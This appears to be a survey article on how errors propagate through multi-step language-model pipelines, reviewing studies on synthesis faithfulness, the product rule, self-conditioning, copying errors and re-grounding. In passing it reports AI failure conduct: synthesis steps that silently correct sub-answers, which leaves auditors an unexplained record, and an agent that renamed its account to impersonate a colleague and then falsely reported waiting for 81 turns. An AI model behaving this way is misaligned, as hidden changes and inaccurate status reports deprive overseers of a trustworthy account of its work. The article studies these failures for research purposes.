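# Error propagation in multi-step LLM pipelines whose final step must reuse flawed intermediate answers

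## What is a decompose-solve-synthesise pipeline, and what may its last step change?

A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and returns more text. A decompose-solve-synthesise pipeline is a program that calls the model several times to answer one question, and developers often write one when the question is long or complicated. One call splits the question into sub-questions, further calls answer them, and a last call, the synthesis step, combines these sub-answers. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) calls the three stages decomposing, unit-solving and merging. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calls the last stage "recomposition".

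For example, the problem might be to find the total cost of 12 boxes of 8 pens when each pen normally costs $3 and a sale takes 25% off. A pipeline might split this into finding the number of pens (96) and the sale price of one pen ($2.25). The synthesis step then multiplies the two to get $216.

Now suppose the pen count comes back as 86. The sub-answers then give 86 × $2.25 = $193.50. This is the implied answer, the final answer that follows from the sub-answers whether or not they are right. Whether the synthesis step should return the implied answer or a different one depends on what the developer wants the pipeline for, and published systems differ.

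### How sub-answers travel

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2023) have the model list easier sub-problems and then solve them in order. Their program appends each answer to the prompt for the next sub-problem. The last sub-problem is the original question, so there is no separate synthesis prompt. In the pens example, the wrong 86 would be in the prompt when the model calculated the sale price and would still be there when it calculated the total.

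*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separates the parts further. One model, the decomposer, writes a sequence of sub-queries, and a controller program sends each to a handler, which is either a separate prompt for one kind of sub-task or ordinary software such as a search engine. A handler receives only its own sub-query. The decomposer keeps the history and fills earlier answers into later sub-queries. When it signals that it has finished, the controller returns the most recent answer as the final one. In one example, the task is to join the first letters of "Jack Ryan". The last handler receives two letters and an instruction to join them with a space, and its prompt doesn't mention Jack Ryan. In the pen example, the equivalent would be a handler whose whole prompt is "What is 86 × 2.25?"

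Factored decomposition, the method Radhakrishnan and colleagues favour, gives each sub-question a fresh context, which is a new prompt without the original question or the other sub-questions. They do this so that a hint in the original question, such as a user's guess at the answer, is less likely to influence the sub-answers. The last call receives the original question, its answer choices and all the sub-questions and sub-answers. The method has roots in AI alignment research, where Ought's *Factored Cognition* project explored whether people could solve difficult problems by combining small, mostly context-free contributions from individuals who do not know the big picture.

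Current systems keep this pattern but leave more of the planning to the model. *Hermes* (Li, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a root agent writes tasks for subagents and receives a compact report from each. The subagents are calls to the same model in fresh contexts. Their tasks include sub-questions, independent attempts at the whole problem, and checks on a candidate solution, so a report may contain a complete answer.

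### Correct and faithful are different properties

Give the synthesis step the sub-answers "86 pens" and "$2.25 a pen", and consider three things it might write:

- "86 pens at $2.25 each come to $193.50." This is faithful to the sub-answers and incorrect.
- "The total is $216." This is correct and unfaithful. It is a silent correction, because the text departs from the 86 without saying so.
- "The count of 86 is wrong, since 12 × 8 = 96. With 96 pens the total is $216." This is also correct and unfaithful, but it is an open correction: it names the sub-answer it rejects and states the replacement.

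The open correction is unfaithful because $216 does not follow from 86 and $2.25, and "unfaithful" here describes only the relation between the final answer and the sub-answers. With the silent correction, we cannot tell from the output whether the model repaired the count and then multiplied, or ignored both sub-answers and answered the original question from scratch, which is re-solving.

When the sub-answers are right, a final answer of $216 is both correct and implied by them, so it doesn't show whether the model used them. Faithfulness to sub-results therefore also requires the final answer to change when the sub-answers change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) make this requirement exact in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed function *C* computes the decision from the intermediate results. In their chemistry-grading task, for instance, the grade is the number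 of checklist items marked true. For the pens, *C*(*n*, *p*) = *n* × *p*, so *C*(96, 2.25) = 216 and *C*(86, 2.25) = 193.50, and every edit to a sub-answer has exactly one faithful response. They point out that agreement before any edit shows only self-consistency, since a model can reach the same answer by a shortcut from the original input.

Many real tasks have no such function. For example, the same five sub-reports could be combined into more than one valid market report. Even with multiple-choice questions, Radhakrishnan and colleagues occasionally saw sub-answers that supported more than one choice.

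An implied answer can also be wrong when every sub-answer is right. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) gives the example of a question about Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planning model, the system searched for Hugh's father and then for the father's mother, and got the right name. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as planner and the same search agent, the system searched for Hugh's mother and then for her parents. Each retrieval was accurate, but the final answer was wrong because the planner had decomposed the question incorrectly. Checking individual sub-answers would not find this mistake.

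Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a broader sense. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call stated reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They concede that they can't observe the actual reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect tests. Faithfulness to sub-results is a weaker requirement, because it only compares one piece of text with another. An output can meet either standard without meeting the other. A model might compute $216 internally but write $193.50 because it was prompted to defer to the sub-answers. That output is faithful to the sub-results, but its one line of arithmetic omits part of the model's reasoning. If the model instead openly corrects the total to $216, it departs from the sub-answers but may accurately describe how it reached that figure.

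### Forbidden, permitted or not mentioned

A developer who writes a synthesis prompt can forbid correction, permit it, or leave the matter out.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues forbid the last step from correcting the sub-answers. Their recomposition prompt tells the model that the sub-answers were "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and that it should "defer to them on all matters". No such selection took place, since the same model had just written the sub-answers. The prompt rules out correction by claiming that the sub-answers are correct, whereas a no-correction instruction in the strict sense admits that they may be wrong and still requires the model to use them. Somov and colleagues come close to that in the strongest prompt they tried, where they warn the model that someone may have altered the intermediate results but order it to treat them as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH"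 even against common sense.

The merge prompt used by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tells the model that if it finds mistakes in the sub-solutions, "you can fix the mistakes while you merge". A similar but better-known prompt comes from Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 method in which one model combines the responses of several. As reproduced in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), that prompt tells the model to evaluate the responses critically because "some of it may be biased or incorrect". But those responses are rival answers to one whole question, so the model can hardly avoid rejecting some of them. A model merging sub-answers usually has only one answer to each sub-question, such as a single pen count.

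Pipeline descriptions also commonly omit any rule about what the last step may change. *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering* (2025) describes a final prompt that combines the main question, the sub-questions and the sub-answers and asks for an answer from that context, with no rule for a sub-answer that looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues state no rule either, but their worked examples demonstrate reusing earlier answers, and none shows an earlier answer being questioned. In the letter-joining task, the model answer for a three-word list starts by restating the result for the first two words and builds on it.

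The rule about what the final step may change is separate from what its prompt contains. If the prompt contains only "86" and "$2.25", the step can't correct the error even with permission, because the prompt doesn't mention the 12 boxes. If the prompt includes the original question, the error can be detected even when the rule forbids correcting it. Often the sub-question is enough. For example, "How many pens are in 12 boxes of 8? 86" shows the error without the rest of the problem. The table shows the rule and the prompt contents side by side.

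| Method | What a sub-question call receives | What the last step receives | Rule on wrong sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting (Zhou and colleagues) | Earlier sub-questions and answers, then the next sub-question | The same history, then the original question | Not mentioned |
| Decomposed Prompting (Khot and colleagues) | Its own sub-query | The last sub-query, with earlier answers filled in | Not mentioned |
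| Factored decomposition (Radhakrishnan and colleagues) | One sub-question | Original question, answer choices, all sub-questions and sub-answers | Forbidden |
| Recursive decomposition (Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues) | Its own sub-problem, with any results it depends on | Original problem, sub-problems and sub-solutions | Permitted |

Experimenters can vary the prompt's wording or the step's view (what it is shown) separately. Somov and colleagues keep the original input in the prompt throughout and change only how firmly the wording tells the model to follow the intermediate results. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, vary the view. They start from a strict pipeline, in which each later step receives only the previous step's output, and then add re-grounding, which shows a later step the original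 question again. They did not fully separate view from wording, because the re-grounded prompts supplied the original problem but kept a line telling the step that it did not have it, a contradiction they disclose.

### Why forbid correction?

One reason to make the last step reuse intermediate answers, even when it could fix an error in them, is that people who build pipelines with explicit intermediate results expect to inspect them, edit them and see the final answer change accordingly. Somov and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a rubric score. If the last step may overrule what it receives, it can overrule these edits too. A silent correction also makes the record inconsistent. For example, an auditor who finds 86 pens, $2.25 a pen and a total of $216 cannot tell which figure to believe.

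Ought's main aim was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts, so that machine-learning systems could learn from those actions and repeat them at scale. A last step that quietly re-solved the problem would spoil this data, because the recorded steps would no longer be the ones that produced the answer.

Another motive is measurement. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues model a pipeline's accuracy as the product of the chance of a sound decomposition, the chance of a sound merge, and the chance that each sub-answer is right. To illustrate with the pens, if decomposition and merging each succeed 95% of the time and each of the two sub-answers is right 90% of the time, the pipeline succeeds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of the time, and a single direct call that is right 75% of the time would beat it. They derive from the product that decomposition can help only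 if splitting and merging together are more reliable than solving the problem directly, and each sub-problem is easier than the whole. All of this assumes that the merge works from the sub-answers. If the merge may repair them, they note, it becomes a special way of solving the original problem with extra context, and its success no longer depends on the accuracy of the sub-answers.

Bu and colleagues show how misleading the resulting score can be. On 120 hard arithmetic word problems with no error injected, Qwen3-14B answered 83.3% correctly in one direct call and 56.7% through a strict four-stage pipeline. Restoring the original problem to all three later stages, a repair they call "the single call in disguise", raised the pipeline's score to 86.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct call. Someone who saw only the last figure might credit the decomposition, but the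 later stages could again solve the problem themselves.

The third motive is finding faults. Khot and colleagues compare handlers to functions in a software library, because a developer can debug a poorly performing handler in isolation and plug the improved version back in. That works best if the handler's errors show up downstream. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents on business data, also depends on errors showing up downstream. It separates root failures, which start at one question and cause errors in others that reuse its result, from failures that a question inherits from an earlier one on which it legitimately depends. If a later step silently corrected results, that distinction would be harder to draw, because the root failure would remain but fewer questions would fail as a result.

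### Why permit it?

Developers let the last step override intermediate answers because they expect this to improve the final answer. Someone buying pens wants the right price, even if it doesn't follow from the pipeline's earlier arithmetic. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also had a practical reason. Their program sometimes failed to parse a reference from one sub-problem to another, which left a worker with the instruction "Reverse the following list:" and no list. The merge step had the original problem in its prompt, so it could discard the useless sub-answer and attempt the task directly. If it had been required to use that sub-answer, the parsing failure would have led to a wrong final answer.

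Some indirect evidence suggests that requiring the final step to defer to earlier answers lowers accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 on four question-answering tasks. Factored decomposition averaged 81.8%, against 86.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a single context. But factored decomposition also isolates the sub-questions from each other, so the gap of about four points can't be attributed to the deference rule alone.

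A developer can also let the synthesis step correct errors as long as it reports each correction. The buyer then gets $216, and the auditor learns what happened to the 86. The final score still reflects both the sub-answers and the last step, but an experimenter can count the reported corrections and set them aside. This depends on complete reporting, since an unreported correction looks just like the silent correction to $216.

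## How does one wrong sub-answer reach the final answer?

Suppose again that the pipeline pricing 12 boxes of 8 pens counts 86 pens instead of 96. The result the buyer sees depends on what the later steps do with the 86.

Often the relative error stays the same. The count is about 10% too low, so multiplying it by $2.25 gives a total that is also about 10% too low, $193.50 instead of $216. A later step can also enlarge the relative error. If the buyer has $220 and asks how much will remain, the pipeline subtracts the total and answers $26.50 instead of $4. The answer is still off by $22.50, but it is now more than six times the correct amount.

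A wrong sub-answer sometimes leaves the final answer correct because the way the sub-answers are combined does not depend on the difference. This is called masking. For example, if the question is whether the total exceeds $150, the pipeline answers yes with either the wrong count of 86 pens or the correct count of 96. Any count of 67 or more gives yes, so the count could be 29 pens short without changing the answer. A masked error leaves the final answer faithful as well as correct, since 86 pens do imply "yes". If the question is whether the total exceeds $200, the same 86 gives the wrong answer. Two errors can also cancel by luck. A pipeline that reads 6 pens to a box and omits the discount gets 72 × $3 = $216, which is the correct total.

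A later step may instead repair the count, which is easier if its prompt shows the original question again. The last call may also leave the value out or miscopy it. Accurate copying matters most when the sub-answer was right, since a pipeline can work out 96 and then multiply 69 by mistake.

### The product rule

Suppose a chain has *n* steps and all of them must be right. Let *p*₁ be the probability that step 1 is right, *p*₂ the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. The probability that the whole chain is right is exactly *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*. To simplify this, people assume that the steps are independent and equally hard, so every factor is the same number *p* and the product becomes *pⁿ*. If each step is right 95% of the time, the probability that the whole chain is right is about 77% for five steps (0.95⁵), 60% for ten, and 36% for twenty.

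Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same rule to calculate how long a chain can get before its success rate falls below some level *s*. With step accuracy *p*, the limit is about ln *s* / ln *p* steps. For a success rate of one half, 95% accuracy per step allows about 14 steps and 99% allows about 69, roughly five times as many. They present this as an illustration that assumes constant, independent step accuracy and no self-correction.

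*pⁿ* is the chance that every step is right. The final answer can be right more often than that if later steps mask, cancel or repair some errors.

### Steps that get harder, and steps that affect each other

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, produced early figures by testing GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on nested arithmetic such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. These expressions have to be worked from the inside out. In one condition the model wrote out each intermediate expression, and in another it gave only the result.

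| Levels of nesting | Correct, written out in steps | Correct, answered directly | Share of steps that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 33.78% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 59.28% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 79.61% |

Writing out the steps helped at every depth. But GPT-3's accuracy fell from 66% to 39% and then 17% as levels were added. If each extra level were as hard as the first and failures were independent, it would have fallen to 44% and then 29%. EleutherAI interprets the steeper drop as a sign that the individual steps had become too complex for the model. Formatting errors contributed, as the share of responses with unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps rose from 4.5% to 46.25%.

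The last column may include steps that only inherited an earlier mistake, because it almost matches the share of wrong final answers (at one level, 33.78% of steps and 33.65% of answers). EleutherAI noticed that a response often contained a single mistake, which carried through to the final answer.

A second task defined each function in terms of two calls to the previous one, so the number of evaluations doubled with each level. Accuracy fell from 22.0% to 5.7% to 0.9%. A pipeline that splits its sub-questions into further sub-questions branches in the same way, so each extra level adds many more steps that can fail.

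A model's errors at different steps stop being independent when it can see its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Qwen3-32B almost never missed the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes.

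Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, also appeared in much larger models, including Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which reason at length before each answer, did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong.

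In least-to-most prompting, every call sees the earlier answers, so a wrong one could make later mistakes more likely even in steps that don't use it. This is a reason to prefer pipelines that give each step a fresh context containing only the answers it needs. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced this effect, which they call self-conditioning, in models without thinking. Telling the models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

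### Right sub-answers lost before the final calculation

Like a bad decomposition, a copying error can turn correct sub-answers into a wrong final answer. *Language hooks* (De Mijolla, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model. Each test question combined a school arithmetic problem with a trivia question and asked for the product of the two answers. In one example, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The model has to multiply 623 by the largest passenger capacity of the type of plane used for BOAC Flight 911.

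The comparison covered three methods. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model reasons in writing without tools. ReAct's prompt shows the model how to call a calculator and a search tool. Language hooks are small programs that check each sentence as the model writes it and run a calculation or a search when needed.

| Method | Both sub-answers right | Both right and carried into the multiplication | Final product right |
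|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 36.7% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 31.0% | 30.3% |
| Language hooks | 50.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% |

When ReAct had found both correct answers, it failed to carry them into the multiplication a fifth of the time. De Mijolla and colleagues suspect that the model gets distracted, because by that point a ReAct prompt holds tool demonstrations, search results and the reasoning for both halves. Chain of thought rarely failed to copy a correct pair but, without a calculator, multiplied correctly only 53.8% of the time. All three methods build up one continuous text. These rates may not apply to a separate synthesis call that receives only a short list of sub-answers, because it has much less to search through.

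The same experiment allows a rough check on whether errors in the two halves are independent. Language hooks got the arithmetic half right 80.3% of the time and the trivia half 62.3%. The product is 50.0%, the same as its measured rate for getting both right. For ReAct, the product is 36.8% and the measured rate is 39.0%. Multiplying the separate accuracies can work well when the sub-questions are unrelated.

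Pai and Xian (2026) provide newer evidence on copying in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. This took 196 calls to software tools, which did the arithmetic exactly. The model only had to pass four numbers from one call to the next in the right order. Masking is practically impossible here because MD5 is designed so that a small change anywhere scrambles the result.

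If each step has a 99% success rate, the product rule predicts that about 14% of runs will succeed. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code produced the right one, which implies a per-step success rate of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs on that provider produced no code because they looped, stopped early or were abandoned during development. If all of those count as failures, the per-step rate falls to about 99.2%.

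Since the tools made no mistakes, the wrong codes came from the model passing on a wrong number or skipping or repeating a call. The model most often introduced a new error when reordering the four numbers at the end of a round. Seven of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, so some steps were riskier than others. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic in place of the tools. Correcting all of the second copy's arithmetic did not fix a run in which the main model had miscopied a value.

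*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Inserting extra blocks of text hurt the model's accuracy on a counter it carried from step to step far more than its accuracy on the work within each step.

### When later steps build on the error

A wrong pen count stays a number that anyone reading the calculation can find. In a pipeline that writes reports, later steps turn the wrong number into other numbers and then into prose. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studies this in a strict pipeline of four agents, which are model calls with different role prompts. The researcher, the only agent that sees the company filings, extracts figures from them. The analyst then calculates changes and ratios, the writer produces a short report, and the reviewer checks it for consistency.

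They ran the pipeline with GPT-4o-mini on 140 financial questions and altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, shifting money amounts by 15–40%. In their example, a report on Boeing gives the cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% increase, and the writer attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer has nothing to check the analysis against and approves it as well structured.

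Singh and Pawar model this as a Markov process, in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the current one. The four states are raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible". They also asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims at each stage without access to the filings. It caught 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. Most of the decline came at the first two handovers. Someone who reads only "costs rose 8.3%" would need the previous year's figure to work out the wrong figure behind that percentage.

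A separate program that matched numbers against reference values did better, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. For 23.7% of the altered figures, neither check found anything in the final report. Singh and Pawar say these errors survived undetected, but some may have dropped out of the text. In a version of the pipeline that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks between steps, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report.

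The claim that errors become unrecoverable is based on this Gemini version. Singh and Pawar added a number-matching check at each of the three handovers and treated the share of errors each check missed as the probability of escape. The three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, respectively. They conclude that once errors are embedded in narrative, nearly 90% of them cannot be recovered by any later check.

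Detection gets harder once the figures are in prose, but far less steeply than the published rates suggest. Those rates appear to be shares of all 346 altered figures, including those that had already gone from the text, and by the third check only about a quarter were still there. The three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the altered figures still present at each check. Errors missed at one stage can also be caught later, as happened with at least 30 in the GPT-4o-mini pipeline.

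The product rule underestimated how many errors would escape because the checks were not independent. Multiplying their escape rates predicts that 10.6% of errors get past all three checks, but 23.1% did. The other two checks caught only about 6% of the errors that the first one missed. All three used the same number matching, so if one missed an error because of a figure's format, the others were likely to miss it too.

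Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether later text in a single response depends on the first wrong fact. They collected 111 answers to obscure factual questions, each with a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. ALLaM-2-7B wrote 72 of them, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 21 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 18. They then cut each answer off at the first wrong fact, inserted the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

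Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well as inserting the right one, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the first error caused about half of the later errors. On the 97 answers where the model refused neither version, 54.6% of the continuations were free of errors after the right fact and 60.8% after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the improvement may come from selecting only answers that had gone on to build on their mistake, since almost any fresh continuation was likely to look better.

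The models also had very little knowledge of these subjects. When asked the question again from scratch, they answered 2 of the 111 items correctly, and they never corrected themselves in the original answers. The effect of a correction therefore depends on the last step. Replacing 86 with 96 fixes the total if the last step only multiplies, but a last step that writes prose about something outside the model's knowledge can add new errors to a correct sub-answer, as it did in nearly half of these cases.

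### Predicting how far an error will spread

The product rule treats each step as either right or wrong. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much each agent's text changes when its input contains an error, using a method called Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA).

They run the same system twice on the same question, once normally and once with an injected error. Another model, the observer, compares the two versions of each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. Each comparison therefore yields a list of four numbers, **x**. For every agent *v*, Yu and colleagues then fit two matrices:

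**x**ᵥ(in) = *A*ᵥ **f**ᵥ  and  **x**ᵥ(out) = *M*ᵥ **x**ᵥ(in)

Here **f**ᵥ contains the changes that reach the agent from the injected error and from other agents' messages. *A*ᵥ describes how those changes combine in the agent's input, and *M*ᵥ describes how strongly the agent's output responds. Because *A*ᵥ and *M*ᵥ are full matrices, a factual error in the input can lead to a different kind of error in the output, such as irrelevance.

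REPA predicts the effect on the whole system by multiplying the matrices along each path from the injected error to the final output and adding the products. Suppose there is only one kind of error and two agents in a row. The first agent passes on 0.8 of any change, 0.9 of that reaches the second agent's input, and the second agent passes on 0.5. An injected change of 0.5 should then alter the final output by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. An agent dampens errors if its factor is below 1 and enlarges them if it is above 1. The fitted numbers can't be negative, so the model can't represent two errors that cancel.

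Yu and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using six arrangements of agents and three models: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They compared the predicted and measured rankings of the test conditions by how strongly the output responded to an error. The rank correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Direct regression, which fits a single matrix from the injected error to the final output and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

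REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22–0.24, against 0.25–0.26 for direct regression. So it can help a developer see which arrangement is more sensitive to errors, but it doesn't give the probability of a wrong answer. REPA also had information about where each error entered, while direct regression pooled errors injected at different places into one fit. Some of REPA's advantage may come from that information alone.

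The size of the effect depends on where the error enters. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all agents shared, accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent saw the error, accuracy fell by about 2–4 points. Several of their arrangements had agents vote or debate, so the others could outweigh the one that was misled. A pipeline with only one pen count has no other counts to outweigh it if it is wrong.

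### From the first fault to the visible failure

Researchers know where an injected error starts, but in an ordinary failure someone has to find the starting point, which can be many steps before the failure becomes visible. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

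Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems from two public collections. Claude read the full record of each run and marked the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. The median distance between fault and visible failure was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. The median was 8.5 steps for misread observations and 5 for invented facts. Wang and colleagues also cite a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which errors also occurred early and symptoms appeared late.

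In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong belief. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem. The sample contains only failures, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

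No human checked the annotations either, although the larger collection came with human labels for the decisive mistake in each run. Claude's starting point for the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. In 37 of the 88 runs, it was earlier than the human label, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the human-labelled step acted on it.

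This means that rerunning the step where the answer went visibly wrong will often not help. Wang and colleagues judged that even restoring the agent's own state to just before the first fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it.

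## When can a later step recognise and repair an error?

A later step can correct the pen count of 86 only if its prompt still states that there are 12 boxes of 8. This depends on what Bu and colleagues call re-derivability, which is how much of its required input a step can rebuild from the original problem.

However, models often keep a wrong answer even when they have everything they need to correct it.

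Much of the controlled evidence comes from two September 2026 papers by the same four authors. Both used mainly maths problems and only open-weight models with at most 24 billion parameters, so the numbers may not apply to larger models.

### Showing later steps the problem again

In the first of these papers, Bu and colleagues tested a four-stage pipeline that extracts the facts, sets up the calculation, computes it and formats the answer. On every problem, they added an invented calculation step and an answer line with a wrong value to the first stage's output. Starting from a strict pipeline, they varied how many later stages could see the problem. They re-grounded none, one, two or all three of them, beginning with the one right after the error.

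They ran this on 120 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of a set of school maths problems, using four models with thinking switched off. Their main measure is retention:

retention = accuracy with the fault ÷ accuracy without the fault, with the same stages re-grounded in both runs

The runs with and without the injected error must use the same re-grounding, because re-grounding can also help a pipeline that has no injected error. For Qwen3-14B, the strict pipeline got 20.8% right with the error and 56.7% without it, so its retention was 0.368. With all three later stages re-grounded, it got 60.0% right with the error and 86.7% without it, so its retention was 0.692.

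| Model | Strict: no fault | Strict: fault | Strict: retention | Re-grounded: no fault | Re-grounded: fault | Re-grounded: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 |

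Accuracy with the fault rose by 23 to 39 percentage points on all four models. But on the first three, the fault still reduced the re-grounded pipeline's accuracy by about 30% relative to its accuracy without the fault.

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest retention, but this doesn't make it the most robust model. A single direct call solved 51.7% of the problems, while the strict pipeline solved only 20% (24 of 120) even without the fault. With the fault it solved 16, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Splitting up the task had already removed most of Llama's accuracy and left little for the fault to damage, so only the results from the other three models are useful for judging how well a pipeline recovers from an error.

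Most of the benefit came from re-grounding the stage right after the fault, which means giving that stage the original problem. Qwen3-14B solved 25 problems with no re-grounding. It first solved another 43 when the set-up stage received the problem, 7 more when the compute stage also received it, and none when the formatting stage did too. Re-grounding the set-up stage added about 60 tokens per problem to the 918 that the strict pipeline used.

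Retention, the ratio of accuracy with a fault to accuracy without it, can fall even when both accuracies rise. When Bu and colleagues re-grounded a second stage, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 60.0% with the fault and from 70.0% to 86.7% without it. Retention fell from 0.762 to 0.692 because accuracy without the fault rose by a larger proportion. It is therefore best to report both accuracies alongside retention.

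The gain from re-grounding came from the content of the problem, not from the longer prompt. Bu and colleagues tested this by re-grounding all three stages but replacing some or all of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the number of words the same. With every word blanked, Qwen3-14B got 19.2% right, which was 22% of its no-fault accuracy and about the same as with no re-grounding. Its accuracy rose to 27%, 43%, 56% and 69% of the no-fault level when a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the words were visible. On Phi-4, accuracy was still much lower with the fully blanked prompt, even though it was 3% longer than the readable one.

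Giving every stage all earlier outputs was no substitute for giving it the problem. When stages received only those outputs, Qwen3-14B's accuracy without the fault rose from 56.7% to 78.3%, but its accuracy with the fault stayed at about 22% because the first output was the faulty one.

Bu and colleagues chose their statistical tests after seeing the accuracy curves, and they treat everything except the main re-grounding and blanking comparisons as exploratory. However, the main effects are much larger than the noise. When they reran the Qwen3-14B conditions, at most 4 of the 120 outcomes changed per condition.

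### A reviewer needs the problem too

Developers often respond to errors by adding a model call to review the work. Bu and colleagues tested such a reviewer with and without access to the original problem.

| Model | Fault, no inspector | Fault, inspector without the problem | Fault, inspector with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% |
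| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% |

Without seeing the problem, the inspector did not change the outcome of any of the 120 problems for either Qwen model. But a reviewer that can't check an answer may still change it, which can do harm. In a pipeline with no injected error, the inspector lowered Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3% and Llama's from 20.0% to 6.7%.

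The gains in the last column may not all come from the inspector, because the label on the matching no-fault run suggests that all four later stages saw the problem in this condition. But re-grounding the three ordinary stages had brought Qwen3-14B only to 60.0%, so the inspector probably contributed, perhaps simply by solving the problem again.

### Losing information without making a mistake

A pipeline can also fail through information loss, even when no sub-answer is wrong. Suppose the first stage of the pen problem outputs "12, 8, $3, 25%; find the total cost". Every number is correct, but the next stage doesn't receive the information that 8 is the number of pens in a box or that the 25% is a discount. Checking each sub-answer could in principle find the wrong statement that starts error propagation, but it would not detect information loss.

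In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how this loss affects accuracy without injecting any errors. They compared a strict pipeline with a full one, in which every stage also receives the original problem. Both pipelines used the same model, stages, instructions and output length limit. The "tax" is the full pipeline's accuracy minus the strict pipeline's.

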